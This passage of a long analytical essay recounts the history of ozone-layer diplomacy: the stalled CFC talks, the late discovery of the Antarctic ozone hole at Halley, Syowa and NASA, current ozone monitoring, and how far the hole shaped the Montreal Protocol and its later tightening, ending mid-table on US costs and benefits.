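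European chemical manufacturers attended the talks as observers and presented model results that supported the second half of this argument. They said a ban on sprays would not protect ozone in the long term if CFC use kept growing, and that the threat was distant. The manufacturers stood to gain from such a loose limit, but the calculation above suggests they were right about sprays.

The obvious answer was to adopt both measures. The Governing Council had recommended this, and the third option in the Toronto draft came close to it. The freeze that EPA had considered in 1980 would also have done more than either plan, because it would have held American production at its existing level. The United States had let that proposal lapse, so it was in a poor position to demand anything similar from Europe.

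In October 1984, delegates from several other governments doubted that they needed limits at all, and one said the evidence was too weak to single out CFCs. Some worried that a limit on capacity would give existing producers a permanent monopoly and force developing countries to buy from them. No one knew exactly how much CFC the world was making, because some countries did not report to the manufacturers' association that collected the figures, and UNEP had tried to get the data and failed.

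### Was it reasonable to wait?

The case for waiting was stronger than it looks now. Watson told the negotiators that measurements from 1970 to 1980 showed no trend in total ozone, and the models predicted none yet. The predicted loss had fallen to a fraction of the earlier estimate, and world production was below its peak. If the damage would be small and gradual, governments could reasonably wait for better science and act if the estimates rose again. Even when the forecast was highest, a British government report had said that scientists knew too little for such figures to mean much.

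The lowest forecasts of ozone depletion assumed that CFC production would stay constant, but no rule required it to. After 1983 it grew by an average of 5% a year. A freeze would have made the forecasters' assumption true, and Palmer and Quinn estimated that it would cost the United States no more than $342 million over a decade. The smaller depletion estimates weakened the case for eliminating CFCs much more than the case for stopping their growth.

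Governments also took too much comfort from the fall in the estimates. Within eight years the forecast had gone from 7.5% to 16.5% and then to 2–4%, so the models could easily be wrong again, and the next error might be in the other direction. In January 1985 the American delegate similarly argued that insisting on complete accuracy risked irreversible damage.

Even a small loss of ozone would have been harmful. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the Academy's 1982 report predicted 12,000 to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer for every 1% decrease in ozone. At that rate, a 2% loss would have meant at least 24,000 more cases.

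No model at the time included the Antarctic reactions, so it would be unfair to blame governments for ignoring them. Given what they did know, governments had good reason to delay a complete phase-out but not to give up on a freeze.

The stall may have done less harm than its length suggests. World CFC production was level or falling until about 1982, so a freeze in 1980 would have prevented few emissions at first. The delay in developing substitutes probably mattered more. Under a freeze, companies would have known that the market could not keep growing, and they might have had alternatives ready several years earlier.

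### The Vienna Convention

Negotiators sent both plans to a diplomatic conference in Vienna as alternative versions of the same article in a draft protocol on CFCs. The conference met from 18 to 22 March 1985, according to UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), but negotiators again failed to agree on limits.

On its last day, the conference adopted the Vienna Convention without the protocol. Governments promised to cooperate on research, monitor the ozone layer and exchange information, but the Convention did not require any country to make less of any chemical. It provided a legal framework for adding binding limits later, and the conference passed a separate resolution on a protocol (UNEP 1985). The paper reporting the ozone hole came out two months later.

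## Why the Antarctic ozone loss was found late

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole in *Nature* on 16 May 1985. Their paper, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985), used measurements from Halley, a British station on the edge of the continent, where spring ozone had been falling for up to ten years. A Japanese scientist and a NASA team had also seen very low values, but neither had yet persuaded anyone that something new was happening.

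### How Halley came to have a long record

Halley opened in 1956 as part of the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide programme of measurements that ran through 1957 and 1958. Its founders were not looking for damage to the ozone layer. In *Interview of Joseph Farman* (Norton, 1999), Farman recalled international pressure to keep the new Antarctic stations going after the programme ended. The Survey took over Halley in 1959, and Farman supervised its observatories until 1990. Measuring ozone was one of many routine tasks, alongside recording tides and earthquakes.

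Observers at Halley used Dobson's two-wavelength instrument. Leaving out corrections for light scattered by air and dust, the calculation is:

ozone overhead = (log R − log R₀) ÷ (a × μ)

R is the ground-level brightness of the weakly absorbed wavelength divided by that of the strongly absorbed one. R₀ is the same ratio above the atmosphere, *a* is the difference in how strongly ozone absorbs the two wavelengths, and μ is the relative length of the light's path through the ozone layer, which is 1 when the Sun is overhead and increases as the Sun sinks.

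Nobody at Halley could measure R₀ directly. Observers can estimate it by taking readings at different times on a clear day, plotting log R against μ, and extending the line back to μ = 0, where the light would have crossed no ozone. If the estimate is wrong, or the instrument changes afterwards, the ozone values will be wrong.

The polar night also makes ozone harder to measure. Observers can use moonlight, but the results are less accurate, and the Moon must be high enough and at least half full, according to New Zealand Geographic's *The witches' cauldron*.

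Many stations calibrated their instruments against a single world standard, but the British did not, because Farman thought that shipping a delicate instrument more than 10,000 miles would do more harm than good. He also pointed out that stations sharing a standard share its errors, so their trends are not independent. He and a colleague instead reworked the whole series up to 1976, and he believed the values were comparable over two decades to within 1 or 2%. A comparison with satellite data in 1986 found about that level of agreement. The first year of the series was the weakest, because some of the 1956 records went missing before the Survey took over.

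### Why the British waited to publish

Average October ozone over Halley fell from about 300 Dobson units in 1975 to less than 200 in 1984. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* says that by 1984 the layer was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Solomon told Drollette the loss was "something like half", which is too high for the October averages of 1984. UKRI dates the start of the decline to the late 1970s, while the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole* dates it to the mid-1970s. The start is hard to date because spring ozone varied a lot from year to year before the decline.

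Shanklin was the first to plot the lowest spring values over the long term, and he took the results to Farman in 1983. Farman suspected that the instrument, which had been at Halley for about 15 years, was faulty. He also distrusted October averages. The polar vortex broke up at a different time each spring, and an early break-up let in ozone-rich air, so several late break-ups in a row could look like a decline in ozone.

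Farman had looked for trends before, but in January, February and March, when ozone varied least. This was a sensible way to find a small change that affected the whole year, but the real change was large and came in spring. A paper he published in 1977 contained slight downward trends, which he dismissed as noise because the measurements from Halley and Faraday, another British station, did not match.

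Distance also slowed the work, because full records usually took more than a year to reach Cambridge by ship, as Shanklin explained in a comment on *What did NASA know?* (Gavin Schmidt, 2017), a blog post by a climate scientist. There was also little sense of urgency, because forecasts of ozone loss had been shrinking. Shanklin told Norton that he had wanted to display the decline at a public open day in 1983 or 1984, but the poster said ozone had not changed. Farman did not remember the incident.

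Farman wanted to be sure the decline was real before he told a meeting of the Survey's advisory committee, so on Sunday 11 November 1984 he called Gardiner into the office. They went through the readings taken in direct sunlight, which are the most reliable, and the routine tests with standard lamps. They found no instrumental change large enough to explain the decline.

Farman found another pattern more convincing than the October averages. In the early decades, ozone was about the same at the end of the polar night as at the beginning, but it had since become much lower at the end.

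The formula above gives a further reason to rule out a drifting instrument. An error in log R₀ changes the calculated ozone by an amount proportional to 1/μ, so its effect is larger when the Sun is high. At Halley, μ at noon is about 2.5 in mid-October and 1.6 at midsummer. A drift that lowered the October readings by 100 units would therefore have lowered the midsummer readings by about 150, but the team found no such drop in summer.

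Farman and his colleagues submitted the paper on Christmas Eve. By Farman's account, one referee called the result impossible but said it should be published in case it was true. Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company that made CFCs, saw the paper before publication and objected to the passage blaming CFCs. Farman accepted that the evidence was incomplete, but he kept the passage because CFCs were the only change he could see in the Antarctic atmosphere.

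He later admitted that some of the delay was laziness. He also thought that a year or two earlier the loss would have been too small to settle the argument, but that by 1984 it was obvious without statistics. That is a fair defence of waiting for stronger evidence, but it doesn't explain why the Survey took more than a year to check Shanklin's results.

### Chubachi's year at Syowa

Shigeru Chubachi measured ozone at Syowa, a Japanese station, from February 1982 to January 1983, and found unusually low values in September and October 1982. He presented them at a conference in Greece in 1984. People there told him to check his instrument's calibration, according to a comment by Martin Heimann on Schmidt's post. Chubachi published the results in the conference proceedings and in a Japanese polar research journal, which few ozone scientists read.

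Farman learned of Chubachi's work at Syowa only from a referee's comments on his own paper. He thought it had drawn little notice because Syowa's record was too short to show that the values were exceptional. Syowa is also inside the polar vortex in some years and outside it in others, so the winds alone could explain low ozone there, and Chubachi favoured that explanation. He had measured the ozone hole before anyone recognised it, but with one year of data he could not show that it was growing or connect it to CFCs.

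### The satellite data that NASA kept

The popular story that NASA's software threw away the evidence is a myth, according to Richard McPeters, who headed the team that processed the satellite data. Friedrich Pukelsheim, a statistician, tried to trace the story in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990). He had heard that the code automatically rejected unusual readings, and a German newspaper had printed a similar version in 1987. Crutzen knew the story but suggested asking NASA. McPeters replied that it had started when a colleague who was not working on the data at the time gave a wrong answer in a television interview.

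*Lessons from Ozone*, a blog post, still repeats a milder version of the story, in which the readings sat in archived files "for years" after software flagged them as errors. The delay was much shorter, and people did look at the flags.

The main instrument was the Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS), on the Nimbus-7 satellite launched in October 1978. It made about 50 million measurements a year. McPeters explained that the software kept every measurement but flagged values below 180 Dobson units as suspect, because nobody had reliably measured ozone that low before 1983.

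The limit had a technical reason. A satellite measures sunlight scattered back from the atmosphere, and many different arrangements of ozone can produce nearly the same signal. To choose between them, the software started from 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) reports that total ozone in these profiles ranged from 200 to 650 units. The software could not reliably process readings far outside that range.

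NASA was processing the data about nine months late, partly because its computers were slow and it had no digital links to carry the data. It did not reach the data for October 1983 until the middle of 1984, when the team noticed a sudden jump in the number of flags. They first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was well past its planned life of one year, but soon ruled that out.

Next they looked for measurements from the ground. Halley's new readings were not in the world ozone archive. The Survey had sent in its reworked series, but Farman saw little point in submitting readings he expected to revise. The South Pole station did supply data, but its Dobson instrument had recorded a normal 300 units when the satellite showed less than 180. The station's readings were wrong because observers had used the wrong wavelengths, and its scientists did not publish the correction until 1986.

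The team accepted the satellite values only after the South Pole station sent new readings in October 1984 that agreed with them. In December, the same month Farman submitted the British paper, the team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague. They had therefore recognised the low ozone before the British paper came out.

Farman gave a harsher account in an oral history for the British Library, which a reader quoted under Schmidt's post. He said NASA had flagged about 70% of the October data but "no-one was looking at it". The December summary described the low values in both 1983 and 1984, which counts against his claim that no one was looking. But he had reason to complain about how slowly the data were processed.

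The two groups also missed a chance to compare their measurements. On 10 October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's centre at Wallops Island, reporting values of about 200 units and asking whether satellites could confirm them. Wallops ran balloon measurements, while another NASA centre, Goddard, handled the satellite data. A manager replied that he had passed the letter to a colleague, but Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone at Goddard saw it. Goddard could not have answered immediately, because it had not yet processed that October's data, but if the letter had reached the people working on the data, they would have known in mid-1984 that another station's measurements supported their low readings.

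### Why nobody expected the loss there

Slow computers and a lost letter delayed the discovery of the Antarctic ozone loss by months. The larger problem was that scientists had been told to expect a small change in ozone somewhere else.

In the gas reactions the models covered, chlorine destroys ozone fastest at an altitude of around 40 kilometres, where ultraviolet light produces plenty of free oxygen atoms. There is little ozone at that height, so the predicted fall in total ozone was only about 1% per decade. Lower down, where most of the ozone is, nearly all the chlorine in the models stayed in inactive reservoir compounds.

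Farman and colleagues also criticised the reliance on one-dimensional models, which calculate how the atmosphere changes with height but not with latitude or longitude. Many forecasts came from these models, which represented conditions at 30° north, about the latitude of Cairo, and scientists often treated the results as global estimates. Such a model has no polar night or polar vortex, and its air never gets cold enough to form the clouds on which chlorine becomes active.

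The models still left out reactions on cloud particles, a gap Molina and Rowland had pointed out in 1974, because nobody had measured how fast those reactions might run. Leaving them out had the same effect as assuming they never happened.

The forecasts then influenced how people looked for ozone loss. Farman understood from the theory that high latitudes were the last place to look. When contamination damaged the optics of the Nimbus-7 instruments, an expert panel judged the instruments unsuitable for monitoring ozone depletion because the predicted changes were so small. The instruments could still detect a loss of a third. The standard profiles and the 180-unit limit were based on the assumption that future ozone would resemble past ozone.

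Even after the discovery, scientists disagreed about the cause. Farman's team proposed that extreme cold altered the balance between chlorine and nitrogen compounds, but Farman later said that this might have explained a loss of 10 or 15%, not 30%. Others suggested that rising air was carrying ozone-poor air into the stratosphere, or that the Sun's activity cycle was responsible. In 1986, Solomon and others proposed that reactions on polar clouds were causing the loss, and an aircraft expedition in 1987 provided the decisive evidence that chlorine was responsible.

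### How much earlier could anyone have found it?

In Guan and colleagues' simulations, even perfect instruments could not have detected the Antarctic loss before 1976. A rough calculation gives a more realistic date. Suppose October ozone at Halley fell steadily from 300 units in 1975 to 200 in 1984, and natural variation had a standard deviation of 20 units, so that a value below 260 would be rare. Ignoring the random variation, ozone would have dropped below 260 in 1979. A cautious scientist might have waited until 1981 to see three low Octobers in a row. Allowing a year for the records to reach Cambridge and some time for checks, the Survey could have published in 1982 or 1983.

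This would have required someone to plot the spring data every year, and nobody had a reason to. The evidence would also have been weaker, with a loss of about 20% instead of a third, and no known reaction to explain it. Readers would probably have suspected the instrument, as they did with Chubachi.

Finding the hole two or three years sooner would have reduced the damage only if governments had also acted sooner. Chlorine was rising by about 100 parts per trillion a year, so an equally strict treaty two or three years earlier would have lowered the eventual peak by 200 to 300 parts per trillion, or 5 to 8%. The delay in finding the hole added relatively little chlorine and was alarming mainly because it revealed how wrong the forecasts were.

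### If Halley had closed

The discovery of the ozone hole did not depend on Halley's record alone, though the record was a stroke of luck, as people who hold the alarming reading often point out. NASA's team presented the first satellite map of the hole in Prague in August 1985, three months after the British paper, and had submitted the talk's summary without knowing Farman's results. Schmidt concludes that NASA, the South Pole group or Japanese researchers would soon have reported the hole if Farman had not.

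Without Halley's measurements, the world would probably have learned of the hole a few months later and argued about its cause for somewhat longer. In 1985 the Nimbus-7 record was less than seven years long, and the Sun's activity cycle lasts about eleven, so satellite data alone could not rule out the Sun as the cause. Shanklin pointed out that Halley's record covered more than one cycle and should have ruled out the Sun immediately. The South Pole station had measured ozone since 1961 and could have served the same purpose, but its scientists did not publish the long-term decline in its measurements until 1986.

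That estimate assumes the satellite kept working. NASA had designed it to last a year, and its ozone instruments degraded within that time. If the instruments had failed completely and Halley had closed, the only long record near the pole would have come from a station that reported normal ozone in October 1983. But its 1984 readings were correct, so scientists there would presumably have noticed the decline within a few years. Crutzen's fear of a much later discovery is more plausible for a world with no Antarctic measurements than for one without only Halley's.

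### Ozone monitoring today

A sudden loss as large as the one over Antarctica would be hard to miss now. Schmidt notes that satellite ozone data are available in real time, so people around the world would see a surge of suspect readings and could email ground stations to check them.

Slow changes are harder to measure. The Antarctic hole varies with the weather, so it is hard to judge the trend from one or two years. WMO (2026), the World Meteorological Organization's latest ozone bulletin, ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. But the 2026 hole was about 5 million square kilometres larger than average when it peaked on 12 September, according to *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico* (2026), a Brazilian weather report.

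Ozone over the northern middle latitudes is now about 2% below its 1964–1980 average, the same report says. That is close to the error that Farman gave for a single Dobson instrument. Averaging many stations helps, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of stations:

error of the average = error of one station ÷ √(number of stations)

Averaging across 25 stations reduces an error of 1.5% to 0.3%, but only if the stations' errors are independent. If every station has inherited the same mistake from a world standard, averaging leaves it unchanged, which is why Farman wanted some stations to calibrate their own instruments.

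Long records are particularly valuable for this work. The longest, from Arosa and Davos in Switzerland, reached 100 years in 2026 and includes measurements from before CFCs. Yet Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that WMO says the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing as the ground network shrinks. Halley was due to be empty again during the Antarctic winter of 2018, and Shanklin tested an automatic system for recording ozone there the summer before.

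Satellites cannot fully replace the stations. Individual instruments rarely last long enough to measure a recovery that takes decades, so researchers join their data into longer records. Steinbrecht and colleagues use several of these combined records to follow ozone at different heights. One includes data from SCIAMACHY, a European instrument that stopped working in 2012, and another includes data from OSIRIS, launched in 2001. A third instrument, SAGE III, is attached to the International Space Station and can operate there only as long as the station does.

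These three instruments view the atmosphere at an angle, towards the edge of the Earth, and can measure thin layers of air separately. Instruments that point straight down measure total ozone well but give much less detail about how it varies with height. If the three stopped operating and were not replaced, scientists would still see an ozone hole but would find it harder to tell which layer was changing and why.

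Ground measurements help researchers join satellite records and catch instruments that drift. But they can also be wrong, as the South Pole readings of 1983 showed. Steinbrecht and colleagues report that the sparse station data do not always agree with satellites. When a satellite and a station disagree, scientists need a third measurement to work out which is wrong. Bhartia and McPeters draw a similar lesson from their own experience and compare satellites to a surgeon's robot, which extends the surgeon's reach but cannot work without the surgeon.

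Governments have begun to address a related gap, in measurements of the ozone-depleting gases themselves. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes three decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol. The parties first asked for a study of regional gaps and costs, then extended it to possible station sites. In the third decision, they encouraged the evaluation of suitable sites and asked the Multilateral Fund to consider how it could support a few pilot projects. New gas-monitoring stations could help locate illegal emissions, but they would not replace the instruments that measure ozone overhead.

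## What the ozone hole did to the negotiations

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after British scientists reported the ozone hole, and popular accounts often treat the discovery as the reason they signed. IISD describes the treaty as "spurred on by the discovery". The Option Space, a newsletter about AI and international cooperation, calls the hole a warning shot, meaning an event alarming enough to prompt action but less severe than the catastrophe it warns of.

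Scientists still disagreed about what had caused the ozone hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Benedick maintained that the negotiators had deliberately set the hole aside. Karen Litfin, a political scientist who studied the talks, argues that the hole influenced them anyway.

### A deadline set before the discovery

The Vienna conference passed its resolution on a protocol two months before the British paper on the hole, so the hole cannot explain why governments were negotiating. According to *Ozone Diplomacy*, the United States and its allies introduced the resolution at the last moment. It asked UNEP to reopen talks and aim for a binding protocol in 1987. European industry opposed it and many governments were "at best unenthusiastic", but it passed with help from Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands and pressure from Tolba at UNEP.

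The resolution also called for a workshop on the science and on the costs of possible controls. Formal negotiations began in December 1986 and took nine months, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). Governments therefore completed the treaty on the schedule they had set before they knew about the hole, but they could easily have missed the deadline or met it with a much weaker agreement.

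### The case that negotiators ignored the hole

Benedick wrote in his book on the talks that negotiators left the hole out because no theory could explain it. *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (2023), a historical study of NASA's pictures of the hole, reports that many officials and scientists said the same in interviews. It also quotes Edward Parson, who found that the records of the talks and the scientific advice to negotiators were consistent with this claim.

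The American delegation took this approach because basing the case on the hole was risky. If the hole had turned out to be natural, opponents of controls could have used the mistake to discredit the whole effort. Forecasts of global ozone loss were also uncertain, but they did not depend on knowing what caused the hole.

An official international assessment, to which about 150 scientists contributed, was just as cautious. It appeared in 1986, shortly before the formal talks, and used the phrase "ozone hole" only when discussing the 1982 eruption of the El Chichón volcano and unusual air movements linked to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific.

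The treaty's limits also support Benedick. They halved CFC consumption and only froze halons, which made some sense if the danger was a gradual loss several decades away. A government convinced that CFCs had already destroyed a third of the ozone over Antarctica would have had good reason to demand stricter limits. This evidence isn't conclusive, because negotiators may have wanted them and failed to get them.

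### The case that it changed the talks anyway

Litfin is more concerned with how people interpreted the evidence than with what it proved. India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, a review of her book, says that she treats competing kinds of knowledge as the critical factor in the negotiations. People could take an unexplained hole as a reason to wait for better science, or equally as a reason to act at once because the models had missed something enormous. Litfin argues that the hole created a "sense of crisis", which favoured acting at once.

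Some people present support her. One delegate told Reiner Grundmann, a sociologist, that Watson had shown pictures of the hole in presentations at the start of the Montreal talks. The delegate compared the decision to exclude it with a judge telling a jury to disregard a remark: "You can strike it from the record but it's in their brain."

Watson gave a similar account in his conference paper *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*. He acknowledged that the Protocol did not explicitly take the ozone hole into account but called the hole "a major driving force". He told Grundmann that its continental size and its return every spring had particularly impressed delegates from the European Community. Solomon also told Drollette that the hole had "a large role" in getting many countries to join the effort.

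Watson was well placed to spread the news because he worked for NASA, where he saw the satellite maps early, and chaired the 1986 assessment, which printed several of them in colour. In *Interview with Robert Watson* (Grundmann, 2015), he explained why policy needed a single international assessment. Earlier assessments had been national, so governments could dismiss each other's science. The 1986 assessment gave the maps official standing, even though its text did not blame CFCs for the hole.

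The public also saw images of the hole. On 7 November 1985 the *New York Times* printed a map of it supplied by Donald Heath, a NASA scientist. American public television broadcast a documentary called *The Hole in the Sky* in February 1987, and it aired in Britain on 3 September, less than two weeks before the signing. NASA had chosen colours that made the area look like a distinct hole instead of a gradual thinning.

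*Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* acknowledges that nobody can measure the effect of this publicity, and that ozone received much less coverage than subjects such as the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. *New Scientist* ran many articles about ozone between the discovery and the signing, but none included a picture of the hole. The magazine's reviewer complained that the documentary had focused on a phenomenon that might have nothing to do with CFCs, when the case against CFCs was stronger elsewhere.

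But uncertainty about the cause did not stop people from supporting controls. In Grundmann's *The role of expertise in governance processes*, an American scientist who had argued against human causes of the hole compared precautionary limits to fire insurance, which people buy without predicting a fire.

### Why both accounts can be right

Benedick's claim is mainly about the arguments negotiators used, while Litfin's is about why delegates were willing to agree. Both could be true, because a delegate could worry about the hole without ever mentioning it in a speech.

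Something beyond the official evidence seems to have influenced Europe's change of position. In early 1985 the European Community wanted only a cut in sprays and a cap on production capacity. In September 1987 it accepted a 50% cut in CFCs for all uses, even though measurements outside Antarctica had still not shown a clear loss of ozone. The hole was the most alarming new finding between those dates, and Watson specifically remembered its effect on European delegates.

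But CFC production was also growing again, and American pressure for a treaty had increased. And the recollections come from people describing their own influence, often years later. At most, the evidence supports the claim that the hole made a strong first treaty easier to agree. It doesn't show that governments would have failed without the hole.

### Testing the rival explanations

By 1986, scientists had several theories about the hole. Three of them made different predictions about the air inside it, so an expedition could test them.

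| Explanation | What the air inside the hole should contain | What scientists found |
|---|---|---|
| Rising air carried ozone-poor air up from below | More nitrous oxide, a gas that comes from the ground | Unusually little nitrous oxide |
| Strong solar activity produced nitrogen oxides that destroyed ozone | More nitrogen dioxide | Very little nitrogen dioxide |
| Reactions on polar clouds made chlorine active | A lot of chlorine monoxide and little nitrogen dioxide | Both |

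The volcanic explanation had a simpler problem. Ozone over Halley had begun to fall before El Chichón erupted.

Solomon led an American expedition to McMurdo Station, on the Antarctic coast, in the southern spring of 1986. Her colleagues used balloons to measure ozone at different heights. They also estimated the amounts of other gases overhead, using ground instruments that detected the wavelengths of radiation each gas absorbs or emits. They found little nitrogen dioxide, which counted against the solar theory, and a large amount of chlorine monoxide at the heights where ozone was disappearing.

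A team from the State University of New York published its chlorine measurements in *Nature* on 30 July 1987. The team said the measurements left "little doubt" that chlorine chemistry was directly involved. Negotiators could therefore have known, seven weeks before they signed, that the evidence against CFCs was getting much stronger. But instruments at a single station could not show what happened at the edge of the hole, where normal air met depleted air.

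In a 2001 address to the American Physical Society, Benedick said that the British government stopped funding its scientists' Antarctic ozone work in 1985, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association took over the funding. The association opposed strong controls, but its members wanted the uncertainty resolved so that they could plan.

### The flight of 16 September 1987

In August and September 1987, a NASA-led expedition flew two research aircraft over Antarctica from Punta Arenas in southern Chile. One was a DC-8 airliner fitted out as a laboratory. The other was an ER-2, a version of the U-2 spy plane that could cruise at about 18 kilometres, inside the ozone layer.

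The ER-2 carried an instrument built by James Anderson, a chemist at Harvard University, and his colleagues. Chlorine monoxide is difficult to measure directly at such low concentrations, so the instrument added nitric oxide to the incoming air to free the chlorine atoms:

ClO + NO → Cl + NO₂

A lamp then made the chlorine atoms glow at a particular ultraviolet wavelength. The brightness of the glow showed how many atoms there were, and therefore how much chlorine monoxide the air had contained. Another instrument measured ozone at the same time.

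On 23 August, chlorine monoxide rose steeply as the plane entered the polar vortex, but ozone inside was still close to its level outside. The plane crossed the edge of the vortex again on 16 September, the day governments signed the treaty. Chlorine monoxide rose to about 1,000 parts per trillion, roughly a hundred times the normal level at that height, and ozone fell by more than half over the same stretch of the flight. Even small rises in chlorine monoxide matched small falls in ozone.

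The September flight alone might have shown only that air in the vortex happened to contain a lot of chlorine monoxide and little ozone. The August flight made that explanation much less plausible, because chlorine monoxide had appeared while ozone was still plentiful, and the ozone then disappeared from the same region.

The chemistry also helps explain why the change was so sharp. In the main Antarctic cycle, two molecules of chlorine monoxide have to meet, so the speed of the cycle depends on the square of their concentration:

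speed of ozone loss = constant × (chlorine monoxide)²

A hundredfold increase in chlorine monoxide therefore makes this cycle run about 10,000 times as fast, if temperature, pressure and sunlight stay the same.

The measurements suggested that chlorine was involved in the ozone loss and that some of that chlorine came from industry. Benedick told the Senate that natural sources supplied about 600 parts per trillion of chlorine. The measured chlorine monoxide alone exceeded that amount, so natural sources could not account for all of it. Weather contributed to the ozone loss but could not explain it without chlorine.

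Scientists announced their latest Antarctic findings, still preliminary, in Washington on 30 September. They had not shared them during the final round of talks, so the most persuasive evidence about the cause could not have influenced the treaty.

### The Ozone Trends Panel

Watson had set up the Ozone Trends Panel in 1986 to resolve a discrepancy between ground-station and NASA satellite measurements of global ozone loss. The panel re-examined the earlier measurements and added the results of the 1987 expedition. According to *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy*, it found that the satellite had overstated the loss, but that the loss was real.

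The panel reported in March 1988 that ozone had declined by small but significant amounts between 1969 and 1986 over heavily populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere, including North America, Europe, China and Japan. The panel also attributed the Antarctic hole to CFCs and halons.

In his 2001 address, Benedick dated the proof that CFCs had caused the hole to March 1988 and said that governments then "moved rapidly to strengthen the treaty". But the results announced the previous September had already persuaded many scientists that CFCs were the cause. The panel contributed more by showing that ozone was also declining where most people lived. The models behind the treaty had failed to predict either the hole or the extent of this wider loss, so governments could no longer assume that any errors in the forecasts would overstate the damage.

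### Why halving CFCs was not enough

Benedick attributed the hole to crossing a threshold. Chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled from its natural level before anyone saw an effect on ozone. Once chlorine passed about 2,000 parts per trillion, ozone collapsed each spring. His claim that the earlier increase had no effect is too strong, because Guan's team found human-caused ozone loss in simulations of the 1950s, though that loss was much smaller and in a different place.

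By 1988 the concentration was about 3,000 parts per trillion and rising. Scientists concluded that closing the hole would require a return to 2,000 or less. A rough calculation shows why the Montreal limits could not achieve this. If emissions stay constant for long enough, the amount of chlorine settles at:

long-run chlorine = natural chlorine + (chlorine added each year × average lifetime)

The table uses the earlier estimate of 100 parts per trillion of chlorine added each year and an average lifetime of 75 years, between those of CFC-11 and CFC-12. It treats all industrial chlorine as if it came from CFCs.

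| Cut in emissions | Chlorine added each year, parts per trillion | Long-run chlorine, parts per trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 8,100 |
| 50% | 50 | 4,350 |
| 68% | 32 | 3,000 |
| 81% | 19 | About 2,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 600 |

A 50% cut would have let chlorine keep rising to more than twice the level at which the hole appeared. Even a cut of about two-thirds would only have held chlorine at its 1988 level, and the hole would have been permanent.

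With an 81% cut, chlorine would have taken centuries to get close to its long-run level, even though that cut looks sufficient in the table. With a 90% cut, it would have fallen to 2,000 parts per trillion in about 70 years. Ending all emissions immediately would have shortened that to about 40 years. These figures leave out leaks from old equipment, which would have slowed the decline.

Once governments accepted that CFCs had caused the hole, and wanted it to close within a lifetime, they had a strong reason to stop producing them entirely. The treaty's first scientific assessment reached the same conclusion in 1989, and governments met in London the following year and agreed to phase out CFCs.

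### Which evidence explains which decision

The order of events rules out some common claims about the hole and leaves others plausible.

| Evidence or event | When it became available | First treaty, 1987 | Tightening, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna resolution | March 1985 | Explains why talks resumed and why they aimed for 1987 | No direct effect |
| British paper and satellite maps | May to November 1985 | Probably added urgency | Prompted the research that established the cause |
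| Chlorine measurements from the 1986 expedition | July 1987 | Possibly reinforced existing concern | Supported the case against CFCs |
| Results of the 1987 aircraft expedition | 30 September 1987 | Too late | Settled the main dispute about the cause |
| Ozone Trends Panel | March 1988 | Too late | Showed losses over populated areas and made the 50% cut look inadequate |

The case that the hole caused the tightening is therefore much stronger than the case that it caused the first treaty. It was not the only cause, since the panel's evidence from the Northern Hemisphere would have worried governments even without the hole, and cheaper substitutes made a phase-out easier to accept. But a small decline in ozone over the middle latitudes might have led only to a larger cut rather than a phase-out. The collapse over Antarctica gave governments a reason to bring chlorine back below a particular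 level.

### What made the warning usable

The Option Space lists five conditions under which a warning shot is more likely to produce an international agreement: existing institutions, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests and available solutions. It argues that nearly everything was ready when scientists discovered the hole, which exaggerates how prepared governments were. In 1985 the cause was unclear, and people were not yet suffering obvious harm in several countries. The post also counts the Multilateral Fund among the tools in the treaty, but governments created it only in 1990.

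The ozone hole had a slightly different set of advantages:

- People could see it on a map. They did not need to understand the chemistry to recognise that something had changed.
- Scientists could measure it repeatedly. The hole returned each spring, so they could plan expeditions to arrive while it was forming and check whether the results held the following year.
- They could trace it to a cause. Rival theories predicted different gases in the same air, and aircraft could collect the evidence. Even so, the work took more than two years.
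- It did little immediate harm to people. The worst loss was over a nearly uninhabited continent, so governments had time to respond before the consequences became severe elsewhere.
- Talks were already under way. Governments had a deadline, a forum and draft limits before the hole appeared, and after 1987 they had a treaty they could tighten.

Several of these advantages depended on luck. Nobody chose where the damage would be worst, and the governments that passed the Vienna resolution did not know they would soon need it. Benedick drew a more cautious lesson from the hole than those who celebrate it as a timely warning. He told the Senate that nature does not always provide "convenient early-warning signals of disaster".

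## Why the producers and governments agreed

The reassuring and alarming readings both treat restricting CFCs as difficult. A third view is that the problem was unusually easy, so solving it proves little about harder ones. Jehn leans this way when he compares ozone with climate change. A few countries and companies made a single group of chemicals, and CFCs were only one of the companies' many products. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the danger of skin cancer was easy to communicate and reasonable substitutes were available.

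The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the fullest version of this view in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). He argues that the ozone treaty worked much better than the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, because the United States, following its own costs and benefits each time, pushed hard for the first and rejected the second.

### What the United States stood to gain

Sunstein relies on an EPA estimate from the time, which he takes from a book by the economist Scott Barrett. The amounts are in billions of 1985 dollars.

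| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

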